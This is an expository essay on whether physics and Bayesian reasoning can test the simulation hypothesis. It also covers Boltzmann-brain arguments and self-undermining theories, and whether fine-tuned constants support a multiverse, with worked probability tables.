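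The people inside would not notice the delay, because their brains and clocks would run slowly too. But if the computer erases every bit once per step, as Vazza's calculation suggests, each simulated second requires about $10^{67}$ erg, more than four times the energy in the entire mass of the Milky Way. Running the program slowly does not reduce this. A computer that erased nothing could avoid using this energy, but Vazza argues that the computer would have to erase information at least when it corrects errors.

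The result depends heavily on what the program has to calculate. Vazza considers a program that could somehow handle neutrinos in steps of $10^{-20}$ seconds, about the shortest interval anyone has measured directly. By his estimates of the black hole's computing speed, this program would need only minutes or hours to simulate each second.

Edge and Brown (2026) replied with a commentary in the journal that published Vazza's paper, and made their case for general readers in *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*. They argue that Vazza refutes something Bostrom never proposed. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that simulating the whole universe down to the quantum level was obviously infeasible. He thought simulators would need to compute only enough to give people convincing experiences, and could leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior. On this view, simulators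 could make a detector record a neutrino without simulating its path through the planet.

Filling in details only when someone looks would save a great deal of computing, but it might be hard to do. In *Constraints, observations, and experiments on the simulation hypothesis*, Neukart, Indset and colleagues (2022) report an objection by the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder. She asks what program could recognise conscious observers, work out what they are about to examine and fill in the details without ever being inconsistent. Small-scale processes also affect large ones, as in the weather, so a program can't just leave them out until someone looks. Vazza thinks that once many people do experiments and compare results, the computing required would quickly approach that of his simulated planet. Edge and Brown answer that he asserts this without arguing for it, and cite an estimate that a person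 takes in only about 10 bits per second. But that figure does not include the computing needed to run a brain or to keep billions of people's experiences consistent. So neither Vazza nor his critics have found the minimum computing needed for a convincing simulation.

Edge and Brown also object that base reality need not share our physics. Vazza accepts this. He generated a million imaginary universes by varying six constants, including the speed of light and the strength of gravity, each across forty powers of ten. He assumed that intelligent life could exist in all of them. In some, a computer could simulate his low-resolution Earth in real time using the equivalent of one gigawatt, about the output of a nuclear reactor. If the laws of physics are different, he thinks we can't calculate anything. Conscious creatures in *Pac-Man* could not work out that our world has gravity or a third dimension.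 Vazza (2026), responding to the commentary on social media, stood by his result and said he had tested the versions that physics can test.

Appealing to different physics to escape Vazza's argument removes some of the support for the simulation hypothesis. Bostrom estimated what future civilisations could compute from the physics we know, so his estimate gives little information about a base reality with other laws. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes a similar point about size in *On whether we're living in a simulation*. He reasons that a computer must fit inside its universe, so a simulated universe should be smaller than its simulators' universe. On this reasoning, anyone simulating our universe lives in a larger one and is not our descendant. A person can still believe in such simulators, but needs a prior over base realities to say how probable they are.

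### Unprovable truths and running programs

*Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (Faizal, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) claims to rule out every simulation, whatever the physics of base reality. It treats a future theory that unites quantum mechanics and gravity as a formal system, which is a list of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving conclusions. The logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent system of this kind that can express arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

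Faizal and colleagues think that some of these truths are physical facts, such as the exact internal state of a particular black hole. They infer that a complete theory needs an extra source of truths that no algorithm can generate, and that nature contains such a source. They argue that a simulation would omit these truths because it runs an algorithm, and they call the simulation hypothesis "logically impossible rather than merely implausible". As evidence, they cite physical questions that no algorithm can answer in every case, such as whether a material needs a minimum amount of energy to leave its lowest-energy state.

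Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, replies that they confuse proving things about a process with carrying it out. His example is John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes alive, a living cell with two or three living neighbours survives, and every other cell is dead at the next step. No algorithm can decide, for every starting pattern, whether the pattern will ever settle down. Yet any laptop can run the game, because working out the next step doesn't require knowing this.

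The same reply works for the materials. The question that no algorithm can answer is about an infinitely large piece of material, but a simulator only has to calculate how a finite piece behaves for a finite time. Redden concludes that undecidability would prevent a simulation only if getting from one moment to the next required solving an undecidable problem, and nobody has found a physical process that requires this.

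This reply seems decisive, because Gödel's theorem does not imply that physical events depend on unprovable truths. Faizal and colleagues have to assume it. Even if they are right, their argument rules out only an exact simulation on a computer like ours. An approximate simulation might still convince the people inside, and simulators with different physics might have machines that can compute things no algorithm can.

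### A universe that simulates itself

The physicist David Wolpert proves in *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis* (2024) that a universe can contain a complete simulation of itself, under two main assumptions. The first is that an algorithm could calculate the universe's future from its present state, and the second is that the universe contains a computer able to run any program, with memory that can grow as much as necessary. For any future time, there is then a program that calculates the state of the entire universe at that time, including the computer itself. The simulation would have to contain another simulation, and so on, but the proof shows that this regress is not a logical obstacle.

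One of Wolpert's examples shows how this can work. Suppose that at nine o'clock a computer receives a full description of the rest of the universe, and that nothing disturbs the computer afterwards. It only counts the seconds until noon, when its memory contains just the description and the count. It keeps a record of both while it uses the description to calculate the state of the rest of the universe at noon, and finishes at three o'clock. Its memory then contains the complete state of the universe at noon, including the computer's own.

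Wolpert calls this a mild form of cheating, since the computer is idle for the first three hours. His general proof avoids the trick by using a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene, which shows that a program can use its own complete text. But the computer always finishes describing the universe at a given moment after that moment has passed. If it finished describing the universe at noon by noon, its memory would have to contain a copy of itself and a description of everything else, which is impossible because the memory would have to be longer than itself.

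Wolpert does not claim that our universe meets his conditions, and unlimited memory is a demanding condition if we can reach only a finite amount of energy. The theorem removes an objection to the version of the hypothesis in which we are our own simulators, but it provides no evidence for that version. It also shows that, with unlimited memory, simulated universes need not be smaller or less powerful than the ones that contain them, as Aaronson's reasoning suggests.

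In a universe that simulates itself, people inside and outside the computer live through exactly the same events, so no experiment could tell anyone which they were. Wolpert thinks it is meaningless to ask which of them is really us. His view is a problem for arguments that compare the numbers of simulated and unsimulated people. If each version counts separately and there are n levels of simulation, the odds that we are simulated are n to 1, so the probability is 1/2 for one level and 10/11 for ten. But if all the versions are one person, there are no separate people to compare.

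Wolpert describes infinitely many copies. But each simulation finishes after the moment it describes, so only finitely many levels can be complete at any one time, and their number depends on when we count. He suggests that such difficulties may make it impossible to assign any probability to our being simulated, which seems too strong. If we give self-simulation a prior probability of one in a million, it can add at most one in a million to the probability that we are simulated, however we count the copies. The difficulty is more serious for a follower of SIA, who multiplies that prior by the number of copies.

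### Splitting the hypothesis

We can combine these results by dividing the simulation hypothesis into versions that physics can test and versions that it can't. Suppose we give the whole hypothesis a prior of 10%, split evenly between a testable version and an untestable one, and experiments then refute the testable version. The untestable version and the ordinary world keep their odds of 5 to 90, and their probabilities must now add up to 100%, so the probability that we live in a simulation falls from 10% to 5/95, or about 5.3%.

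More generally, if the hypothesis has a prior s and a fraction t of that belongs to testable versions, refuting them all leaves a probability of

$$\frac{s(1-t)}{1-st}$$

| Share of the 10% prior in testable versions | Probability after refuting them |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

How we divide the prior between testable and untestable versions therefore matters as much as the experiments, and we have to decide it before seeing the results. Suppose someone gives the simulation hypothesis a 10% prior and puts 90% of that in testable versions, because they think simulators would almost certainly cut corners. If the search fails, they should end up at about 1%. If they instead say afterward that they had always meant a perfect simulation, and keep their 10%, they have given the perfect version ten times the prior they originally gave it.

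Once only untestable versions of the simulation hypothesis remain, no experiment can lower its probability further. Chalmers argues in *The Simulation Hypothesis* that we can't know we are not in a simulation, and these results don't contradict him. But if we started with a low prior for the perfect version, the remaining probability is also low.

A real experiment usually rules out only part of a testable version. Suppose the 5% belongs to cubic grids, and we think the spacing is equally likely to fall within each power of ten between $10^{-18}$ metres, about the finest scale that particle accelerators have probed, and the Planck length, about $10^{-35}$ metres. The cosmic-ray limit excludes nine of these seventeen powers of ten, so the probability of a simulation falls from 10% to about 7.6%. If we let the spacing go down to $10^{-52}$ metres, the probability falls only to 8.8%. There is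 no obvious lower limit to choose, so we can't say exactly how much Beane and colleagues' result should lower the probability.

### Whether a failed search counts as evidence

Some people would treat finding a glitch in the laws of physics as evidence for a simulation but would not treat finding none as evidence against one. This is inconsistent, because the probability we assign before searching must be an average of the probabilities we might assign afterward. If finding a glitch would raise the probability, finding none must lower it.

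Finding a glitch can change the probability that we are simulated much more than finding nothing does. Suppose we give the simulation hypothesis a probability of 10%, and think that a particular search has a 2% chance of finding a glitch if we are simulated and a 0.01% chance of finding something that looks like one if we are not. Finding a glitch would raise the probability to 96%, while finding nothing would lower it to 9.8%. A failed search is therefore only weak evidence against the hypothesis when the search would probably have failed even if we were simulated.

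The 0.01% is also too low if any surprising observation counts as a glitch. Physicists find anomalies fairly often, usually because of an error or a law they had not yet discovered. *Does the Universe Have Bugs?* (2026) proposes that physicists deliberately look for situations in which supposedly unbreakable limits fail, and explains that the project does not depend on a simulation or a designer. If such failures have a 1% chance of turning up in an ordinary world, finding one would raise the probability of a simulation only to 18%. If the chance is 2%, the Bayes factor is 1, and the search would provide no evidence about simulators whether or not it found a failure.

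A search is therefore more informative if supporters of the hypothesis say in advance what they expect to find. A cubic pattern in the directions of cosmic rays would be impressive because few other hypotheses predict one. Other suggested signs are much vaguer. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible evidence for advanced civilisations, lists rounding errors in the laws of physics and shortcuts to save computing power, which might appear to us as quantum phenomena. Beane and colleagues mention that the small energy of empty space could be a rounding error, left over when someone entered a zero with too little precision. But physicists already knew about both quantum phenomena and the energy of empty space, and a simulation hypothesis written to include them fits the evidence better but must have a lower prior.

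People inside a simulation might also find no evidence of it because the details of how it runs never reach them. Wolpert describes a program that keeps all its data encrypted while it runs. If the simulators lost the key, the data would look like random noise to them, but the people inside would still observe orderly laws. Neukart and colleagues think that no direct observation supports or refutes the hypothesis, and propose to test it indirectly by building simulations that might produce simulations of their own. They expect that if each computer obeys the same laws as the world it simulates and is smaller than that world, the computers will eventually run out of resources and the whole chain will halt. We could observe this in simulations we had built, but we could not record the halting of our own world.

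## Hypotheses that undermine the evidence for them

If astronomers showed that the universe will last for an immense time, they might also give us reason to think that we are Boltzmann brains, whose memories came together by chance. But a Boltzmann brain only seems to remember what astronomers found, so the evidence would support a hypothesis that, if true, leaves us no reason to trust the evidence. The simulation hypothesis may have a similar problem, since its supporters rely on what we have learned about computers in a world that would itself be simulated.

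### Why chance might produce more observers than evolution

Entropy measures how many arrangements of a system's particles would look the same from a distance. Disordered states have far more of these arrangements, so random motion nearly always increases disorder. Ten gas molecules moving at random will all be in the left half of their box about one time in 1,024, and a hundred will be there about one time in $10^{30}$. In general, the chance that entropy falls by ΔS is roughly $e^{-\Delta S}$, so small decreases are far more common than large ones.

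In 1896 Boltzmann suggested that the universe as a whole is completely disordered and that we live in a rare orderly patch. The astronomer Arthur Eddington found the flaw in 1931. A patch that only has to contain observers could be much smaller, even a single brain, and smaller patches would be far more common.

Physicists now trace the order around us to a Big Bang with very low entropy, and in its aftermath evolution makes brains much more readily than chance does. The difficulty comes later, if dark energy stays constant. Carroll explains that space will then empty out but never cool completely, keeping a temperature equivalent to about $10^{-33}$ electronvolts per particle of radiation. He assumes that a working brain needs at least $6\times10^{23}$ protons and neutrons, about a gram. Each proton or neutron has as much energy as some $10^{42}$ particles of the radiation, so forming the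 brain uses up about $10^{66}$ of them. Entropy falls by that amount, which gives his rate of $e^{-10^{66}}$. For a 70-kilogram body the exponent would be 70,000 times larger, so lone brains would vastly outnumber complete people formed the same way.

Carroll compares two universes, each the size of our observable universe. One lasts about as long as ours has so far, and almost certainly contains no Boltzmann brains. The other lasts $e^{10^{122}}$ years, roughly the time a universe would take to return by chance to an earlier state, and contains about $e^{10^{122}}$ of them. Neither contains more than $10^{124}$ ordinary observers, even on a generous estimate.

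Many of these brains would have exactly your present experience. Suppose a brain holds $10^{16}$ bits of information, and one chance-formed brain in $2^{10^{16}}$ matches yours. Dividing $e^{10^{122}}$ by $2^{10^{16}}$ barely changes the exponent.

The brains might not form. Dark energy might fade, or empty space might decay into a state of lower energy first. Carroll and two colleagues have argued that empty space settles into a quantum state that never changes, in which nothing fluctuates. Other physicists think that the region we can see has only a finite number of possible states, so it must keep returning to orderly ones. *Time's Arrow and Self-Locating Probability* (2020) argues that theories with and without a low-entropy Big Bang both face the problem, because it concerns where in time we are.

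### Believing a theory that discredits our reasons

If the long-lived theory is true, almost everyone with your exact experience is a Boltzmann brain, so by Elga's indifference principle you should be almost certain that you are one.

Carroll argues that we cannot reject the theory by saying that we are not Boltzmann brains, because a Boltzmann brain could have all our apparent evidence of being ordinary. He also doubts that we should reason as if we were picked at random from all observers. The physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki imagined that biologists gave a 50% chance to a trillion intelligent creatures living in Jupiter's atmosphere. If we reasoned as random observers, the fact that we are human would lower that chance to below 1%, although nobody had looked at Jupiter. Carroll would compare us only with observers who have exactly our data. They all have the data whichever theory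 is true, so the data do not favour the short-lived universe.

Carroll rejects the long-lived theory for a different reason. It is cognitively unstable, meaning that anyone who came to believe it would have to conclude that they had no justification for believing it. He therefore gives such theories a prior probability of zero or very close to it, and advises cosmologists to change any theory that predicts mostly Boltzmann brains, though he accepts that such a theory might be true.

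It is hard to see why a long future should be improbable, as the adviser's rule implies, just because the universe's inhabitants would have difficulty knowing about it. How long the universe lasts does not depend on what they could know. Carroll's defence is partly pragmatic, since we cannot do science if we take seriously the idea that all our data are random.

Elga (2025), in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, argues that the instability is an illusion. He imagines that you swallow a pill you think is aspirin, then read the bottle's label, which names a drug that makes people hallucinate random descriptions on pill bottles. If you trust the label, it seems you should stop trusting it, but if you don't, you seem to have no reason to doubt your eyes.

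Specifying what you believed beforehand resolves the puzzle. If you were certain that labels are accurate and that no other hallucinogen was around, you could see this label only if you had taken the drug. So you should be sure that you took it, even though it makes your reading unreliable. If you thought that many things might be wrong, such as a joke label or failing eyesight, you should conclude that something is wrong without being confident of any one explanation. If you knew that the drug makes people see random strings of letters, a readable label would be strong evidence that you had not taken it.

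Elga concludes that what we see can be evidence that our sight is faulty. Similarly, our experience could in principle support the hypothesis that we are Boltzmann brains, if it were much more probable on that hypothesis than on any other. He thinks this is implausible, because even if the data made an ordinary human life in a small universe very improbable, the probability would be spread among other explanations, such as insanity or an elaborate conspiracy.

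This seems to be a good answer to the claim that nobody could coherently believe such a theory. It also replaces Carroll's special rule with an ordinary question about likelihoods.

### How probable an orderly experience is

Page (2017) answers that question in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay* without needing Carroll's rule. Boltzmann brains form by chance, and most experiences that chance can produce are a jumble. Our experience is orderly, so a theory on which most experiences belong to Boltzmann brains makes ours improbable.

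Suppose there are 100 possible orderly experiences and a million disorderly ones. In the short-lived universe, ordinary observers have each orderly experience once. The long-lived universe contains the same observers, plus enough Boltzmann brains to have each of the 1,000,100 possible experiences a thousand times.

| Theory | Times our experience occurs | Experiences in total | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
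| Short-lived universe | 1 | 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Long-lived universe | 1,001 | 1,000,100,100 | About 1 in a million |

The Bayes factor is about 10,000 in favour of the short-lived universe. If we had thought the long-lived theory 100 times as probable, perhaps because it was simpler, we should now think the short-lived one about 100 times as probable. In general, if there are $N_O$ orderly and $N_D$ disorderly experiences, ordinary observers have each orderly one n times, and Boltzmann brains have every experience p times, the Bayes factor is

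$$1+\frac{p\,N_D}{(n+p)\,N_O}$$

When there are very many Boltzmann brains, p is much larger than n, and the factor is close to $1+N_D/N_O$. Adding more brains then makes little difference, because the factor depends mainly on how many disorderly experiences there are for each orderly one.

If the long-lived theory were true, we would still have a 1,000 in 1,001 chance of being Boltzmann brains. Page argues that we should not believe the theory.

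Page's calculation treats our experience as a random draw from all the experiences in the universe, much as SSA would with a very wide reference class. If we count only people with exactly our experience, as Carroll prefers, the Bayes factor is 1. SIA favors the long-lived theory by a factor of 1,001, because that theory contains 1,001 people with our experience and its rival contains one, so we should probably conclude that we are Boltzmann brains. Page therefore shows that Bayesian reasoning can exclude these theories without a rule about instability, but his argument needs a contested rule about observers. Hartle and Srednicki's example from Jupiter counts against that rule.

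A defender of the long-lived theory might add the assumption that most Boltzmann brains have orderly experiences. This assumption would raise the theory's likelihood, but it is tailored to the data, and nothing about random motion suggests it.

### Experiments and the records of them

Cosmologists rarely have the results that support a theory directly in front of them. Wallace (2022), in *A Bayesian analysis of self-undermining arguments in physics*, calls these results the primary evidence. He calls what a person does have, mostly records and testimony about the results, the proximal evidence. When physicists say that the data support a long-lived universe, they mean the primary evidence, and they assume that the records of it are accurate.

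Suppose an experiment has a 90% chance of a positive result if the universe is long-lived and a 1% chance if it is short-lived. A positive result favours the long-lived theory by 90 to 1. But we have only a record of a positive result. If the universe is short-lived, records are accurate, so the chance of having this one is still about 1%. If it is long-lived, almost everyone who seems to have a record is a Boltzmann brain with random memories. If one in a million of these brains seems to have a record of a positive result, the record favours the *short-lived* universe by about 10,000 to 1.

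Wallace also has a general proof, which Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2024), in *Why I Am Not A Boltzmann Brain*, set out. Let T be the theory, E the records we have, and U the claim that the records are unreliable. The probability that T and U are both true cannot be greater than the probability that U is true, so

$$P(T\mid E)\,P(U\mid E,T)\le P(U\mid E),\qquad\text{and so}\qquad P(T\mid E)\le\frac{P(U\mid E)}{P(U\mid E,T)}$$

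The more confident we are that our records are reliable, the less probability we can give to a theory T that would probably make them unreliable. If we are 99% confident in our records, and they would be 99% likely to be unreliable if T were true, then T has a probability of at most 0.01/0.99, or about 1%.

Dogramaci and Schoenfield point out that a sceptic would not agree that our records are probably reliable. The objection is fair, but Page's argument gives the assumption some support, since a reliable source is much more likely than a random one to produce orderly records. Dogramaci and Schoenfield also note that evidence cannot always be divided into records and results. If we looked up and saw a sky full of Boltzmann brains, there would be no separate record to doubt.

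Rovelli and Wolpert (2024), in *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument*, find a related mistake in the usual reasoning that we are probably Boltzmann brains. That reasoning starts from the laws of physics and our present data. But laws relate conditions at different times, so nobody can learn them from present data alone. We learned them by trusting records of the past. If we keep trusting those records, we should conclude that we are not Boltzmann brains, whose records are unreliable. If we stop trusting them, we have no reason to believe the laws.

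They compare using the laws of physics while discarding the records that support them to convicting Bob on part of the evidence. One video shows Bob in the house where his friend was shot with Bob's gun. A second video shows a robber taking the gun from Bob's coat and firing it. Hiding the second video can make Bob look guilty, just as discarding the records can make us look like Boltzmann brains.

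This criticism shows that the usual argument cannot give anyone a good reason to think they are a Boltzmann brain. It doesn't settle what cosmologists should do if reliable records support a theory on which most people with the same records are deceived.

Rovelli and Wolpert admit to some circularity of their own. We trust the second law of thermodynamics, which says that entropy increases, because of our records, and records are reliable only because entropy increases. They think this is acceptable as long as the whole picture is coherent and predicts well. *Disentangling Boltzmann brains* (2025) shows that what we infer about the past depends on which moment we start from. The basic laws work the same way in both directions of time. If we combine them only with what we know about the present, they imply that entropy was higher in the past, just as it will be in the future, so the present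 order is a chance fluctuation. Adding a low-entropy Big Bang gives the history we believe in. The Boltzmann brain hypothesis and the second law differ only in their starting moment, and in that respect the paper finds them equally legitimate. The preference for the Big Bang must therefore come from our priors.

### Schwarz's case against indifference

Carroll, Page and Wallace all give up the long-lived theory in their replies. Schwarz instead gives up indifference about who one is. In his three-step derivation, "Physics" stands for everything we take ourselves to know about the physical world, and "Boltzmann" stands for the hypothesis that one is a Boltzmann brain.

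1. Physics includes the fact that we live on a planet about 150 million kilometres from a star. A Boltzmann brain does not, so P(Physics | Boltzmann) = 0.
2. Physics implies that there are many Boltzmann brains with experiences just like ours, so by indifference P(Boltzmann | Physics) is high.
3. Therefore P(Physics) is low.

We can check the last step by writing the probability that both are true in two ways:

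$$P(\text{Physics})\,P(\text{Boltzmann}\mid\text{Physics})=P(\text{Boltzmann})\,P(\text{Physics}\mid\text{Boltzmann})$$

The right side is zero, so if P(Boltzmann | Physics) is high, P(Physics) must be zero. A less extreme premise gives Schwarz's more moderate conclusion. If P(Physics | Boltzmann) is 1/1,000 and P(Boltzmann | Physics) is 0.99, then P(Physics) is at most about 0.1%. Schwarz infers that we must either stop trusting our empirical methods or reject indifference, and thinks we should clearly do the latter.

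The second step is doubtful, however, because indifference applies only among the observers we might be. If we are given that we live on a planet, we cannot be Boltzmann brains, so a supporter of indifference would say that P(Boltzmann | Physics) is zero.

We can repair the derivation by dividing Physics into two claims. Cosmos is the claim that the universe contains vast numbers of Boltzmann brains with our experiences, and Planet is the claim that we live on a planet. Indifference implies that P(Planet | Cosmos) is tiny, so the probability that both are true is tiny too.

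But two claims can be improbable together even when one of them is almost certain. Someone could give Planet 99% and Cosmos less than 1%, which is roughly what Page recommends. They would still trust almost everything science has found and give up only a prediction about the very distant future. So Schwarz's two options are not the only ones. He can reply that the prediction comes from the same methods as the rest of physics, and that it is strange to reject it just by counting observers.

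Dogramaci and Schoenfield make that reply precise. Suppose you learned that you were a Boltzmann brain. Your experiences would be random, so they would not be evidence about the universe, and you should give less than 50% to the theory that most people with your experience are Boltzmann brains. Now suppose you learned instead that you were an ordinary observer. If indifference is right, this is evidence against the theory, because on that theory almost nobody with your experience is ordinary. You should then give it an even lower probability. So even if we knew that our telescopes and memories were reliable, no astronomical evidence could make the theory more likely than not. Dogramaci and Schoenfield regard this as absurd and reject indifference.

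A follower of the self-indication assumption (SIA) can avoid the result, because under SIA, learning that you are a Boltzmann brain is strong evidence for a universe with very many of them. But SIA also favours the long-lived theory from the start, and indifference then implies that we are Boltzmann brains.

If we reject indifference, we can accept the long-lived theory and still believe that we are ordinary. But if that theory is true, nearly everyone who has our experiences and reasons this way is wrong to think they are ordinary. Dogramaci and Schoenfield answer that a question about oneself differs from a question about a randomly chosen duplicate. My evidence gives me no information if I am a Boltzmann brain, but it may still be good if a duplicate of mine is one. Schwarz relies on a low prior for all sceptical hypotheses, and he sees no reason to raise it when the deceived observers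 share a universe with undeceived ones.

The answers are coherent, though they will not satisfy someone who thinks equal evidence requires equal confidence. Dropping indifference everywhere would go too far, since it still seems reasonable in cases like that of Al and his duplicate. Schwarz needs only an exception for observers who are radically deceived.

### Whether there is a fact about which observer one is

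All these arguments assume that you are either an ordinary observer or a Boltzmann brain and don't know which. Müller, an idealist, denies this in the exchange he and McQueen published in July 2026. On his theory, you are a pattern of data that both kinds of brain represent. Asking which kind you are is like asking whether the number five is the number of fingers on your left hand or your right.

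The theory can still predict what you will experience next, using Solomonoff's method. Continuing your present state with normal life on Earth takes a shorter program than continuing it with sudden disintegration in empty space, so you should expect normal life, however many Boltzmann brains there are. Cosmologists therefore cannot use the number of Boltzmann brains to reject a model.

McQueen, the realist, asks what these probabilities are probabilities of. If a self moves from one pattern to the next, a friend's self might move to a Boltzmann brain's next state mid-conversation, and it is unclear who you would then be talking to. If "self" is only a convenient name for a connected series of patterns, something has to connect them, and Müller's theory has no underlying physical world to do it.

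He also doubts that the theory makes disintegration improbable. An insect walking towards the edge of a table may have signs of the edge in its nervous system, so its fall would be predictable from its state even if it is unaware of the danger. Similarly, a Boltzmann brain's outer layers might contain traces of the emptiness around it.

Müller replies that quantum mechanics is useful even though physicists disagree about what its probabilities mean, and that his theory does not need selves. As for the traces, a typical brain formed by chance would be almost uncorrelated with its surroundings, so its next observations would be random noise that no short program could generate from its present state.

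His second reply seems adequate for typical brains, but his approach depends on accepting that regular futures are more probable. This assumption is a prior against scepticism, much like the one Schwarz adopts openly. Someone who doubted it would not have to accept that we should expect normal life.

### What carries over to simulations

A simulated person's evidence might be quite good. If simulated trees are real trees, as Chalmers argues, then astronomy and computer science could be mostly accurate about the simulated world, and perhaps about the simulators' world too. How far each claim holds depends on the kind of simulation.

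Wallace's bound shows this clearly. Suppose again that we are 99% confident in our records.

| Chance that our records are unreliable if the theory is true | Highest probability the theory can have |
|---|---|
| 99% | 1.01% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 1% | 100% |

A theory of Boltzmann brains belongs in the top row, and so does a simulation whose makers invented its physics, if we need that physics to argue that simulations are possible. A simulation that faithfully copies its makers' world belongs near the bottom, where the bound has no effect. Carroll's instability objection also fails against a faithful simulation, because its inhabitants could have good reasons to think they are simulated. Rovelli and Wolpert's criticism would apply mainly to simulations that began recently and contain false records of an earlier time.

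Page's argument is weaker too. Random motion isn't biased toward orderly experiences, but simulators may be. If simulated people have only orderly experiences, $N_D$ is zero and the Bayes factor is 1. If there are as many disorderly experiences as orderly ones, and simulated people have each of them equally often and vastly outnumber everyone else, the Bayes factor is about 2.

Schwarz's derivation needs P(Physics | simulation) to be close to zero. For a simulation of the kind Chalmers describes, it is close to zero only if Physics includes the claim that nothing lies beyond the world we see. Schwarz notes another oddity in Bostrom's original version. It uses evidence that people will run simulations in the *future* to conclude that we are probably in one, but the same evidence implies that this future has not arrived yet.

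Schwarz grants that a believer could treat a limited form of indifference as one of our ordinary empirical methods. Those methods would then lead us to believe in an outer layer of reality without that belief discrediting them, so the belief would be stable. He remains unpersuaded because he gives such hypotheses a low prior.

Someone who believes the simulation hypothesis can answer the objection that it undermines its own evidence by supposing that the simulators have shown us accurate evidence about computers. But this makes the hypothesis narrower, which lowers its prior probability.

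## Fine-tuned constants and the inference to many universes

Nobody can observe a universe that sends us no signals, so people who believe in other universes often argue from a feature of our own. The laws of physics contain constants, such as the masses of particles and the strengths of forces, whose values no established theory explains. Physicists have calculated the effects of changing these values, and for some constants even a small change seems to make life impossible. They call these constants fine-tuned for life, without implying that anybody tuned them.

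The difference in mass between the neutron and the proton is a simple example. Physicists give masses as energies, in millions of electronvolts (MeV). A proton's mass is about 938 MeV, a neutron's is 1.29 MeV greater, and an electron's is 0.51 MeV. If the neutron were less than 0.51 MeV heavier than the proton, a proton and an electron together would have more mass than a neutron, so ordinary hydrogen atoms would turn into neutrons, and there would be no ordinary water.

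The neutron's extra mass also has an upper limit. In the first step of the Sun's fusion, two protons join, and one of them becomes a neutron and emits a positron, which has the same mass as an electron, 0.51 MeV. The joining releases 2.22 MeV, which has to cover both the positron's mass and the neutron's extra mass. The step therefore stops if the neutron is more than 2.22 − 0.51 = 1.71 MeV heavier than the proton. The range is then 0.51 to 1.71 MeV.

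These limits depend on everything else staying the same, and life may be more adaptable than that allows. Deuterium, a form of hydrogen with a neutron in its nucleus, would survive even if the neutron were slightly lighter than the proton, and above the upper limit a rarer reaction might still power some stars.

The range is 1.2 MeV wide, which is narrow only compared with other values the difference might have had. If we spread our probability evenly over every difference up to the mass of a proton, in either direction, the range has a probability of 1.2/1,876, or about 1 in 1,600. If we consider only differences up to 10 MeV in either direction, its probability is 6%. The density of dark energy, for which the physicist Steven Weinberg calculated a limit, is a more extreme example.

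The argument for many universes starts from such improbabilities. Suppose that each universe gets its constants at random, independently of the others, and has a probability p of permitting life. The probability that at least one of n universes permits life is then $1-(1-p)^n$, so the Bayes factor in favour of n universes over one is

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^n}{p}$$

If the probability p that a universe permits life is 1 in 1,600, there is a 99.8% chance that at least one of 10,000 universes does, and the Bayes factor favoring 10,000 universes over one is about 1,600. Adding more universes hardly changes the Bayes factor, because it can never exceed 1/p.

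### The inverse gambler's fallacy

In 1987 the philosopher Ian Hacking objected that this is a mistake gamblers make. A gambler walks into a room, sees someone roll a double six, and concludes that the person has probably been rolling for a while. But this throw had a 1 in 36 chance of being a double six whether it was the first of the evening or the hundredth. Hacking called the mistake the inverse gambler's fallacy. (In the ordinary gambler's fallacy, a person who has seen many failures thinks that a double six is due.)

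White (2000), in *Fine-tuning and multiple universes*, developed the objection that other universes do not make it more likely that *this* one permits life, because its constants do not depend on how many others there are. The support for many universes therefore depends on how we state the evidence. Suppose we give a probability of 2/3 to there being one universe and 1/3 to there being four, and each universe independently has a 1 in 10 chance of permitting life. Learning that at least one universe permits life raises the probability of four universes from 1/3 to about 0.63, but learning that this universe permits life leaves it at 1/3.

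| Evidence | Likelihood, one universe | Likelihood, four universes | Bayes factor for four | Probability of four afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some universe permits life | 0.1 | 0.344 | 3.44 | 63% |
| This universe permits life | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 33% |

White argues that we must use the more specific statement when we know it is true. Suppose he feels sick this morning, and someone suggests that Adam got drunk last night. Adam's drinking would make it more likely that *somebody* feels sick, but it would be silly for White to treat his own sickness as evidence that Adam drank. Palonen's *Bayesian considerations on the multiverse explanation of cosmic fine-tuning* (2008) reaches the same conclusion by comparing four ways of handling the fact that we can only observe a universe with observers in it.

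Isaacs, Hawthorne and Sanford Russell (2022), in *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence*, reject White's conclusion but agree that the general statement is not enough. To see why, suppose we give a probability of one in a million to there being $10^{100}$ universes and otherwise believe there is one. We then read a 410-page book of random letters. There are so many possible books of that length that a universe of limited size could hold only a tiny proportion of them. "Somebody reads exactly this book" is therefore nearly $10^{100}$ times as likely if there are $10^{100}$ universes, and the odds in favour of them become about $10^{94}$ to 1. A history of the Napoleonic wars would support them almost as strongly, so if this reasoning were good, we could discover other universes without physics.

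### Being present only at a successful throw

The philosophers John Leslie and P. J. McGrath replied to Hacking in 1988 that the gambler could have walked in on any throw, whereas we could not have found ourselves in a universe without life. In McGrath's example, Jane falls asleep while an unknown number of people each roll a pair of dice once, and somebody wakes her only if at least one of them rolls a double six. The probability that she wakes is 2.8% if there is one player and 24.6% if there are ten. Waking therefore favors ten players over one by a factor of 8.8.

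White answers with a story in which each of several sleepers has her own partner and wakes only if that partner rolls a double six. Jane, one of the sleepers, has a 1 in 36 chance of waking however many other pairs there are, so she learns nothing from waking about how many there are. White thinks this is the better comparison because if a different universe had permitted life, it would have contained other people. McGrath's story would fit if we had been spirits waiting for any habitable universe to appear.

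Goff (2024), in *Is the fine-tuning evidence for a multiverse?*, removes another difference between Jane's case and ours by changing the example so that she doesn't exist before the dice are rolled. In his version, she learns that the doctor who arranged her conception by IVF rolled dice and fertilised the egg only because they came up double six. It would be odd for her to conclude that many other doctors had done the same. If she learned instead that her own doctor might have rolled repeatedly for the same egg, she could reasonably infer many rolls. But that would be like one universe getting many chances at its constants, which is not what believers in a multiverse propose.

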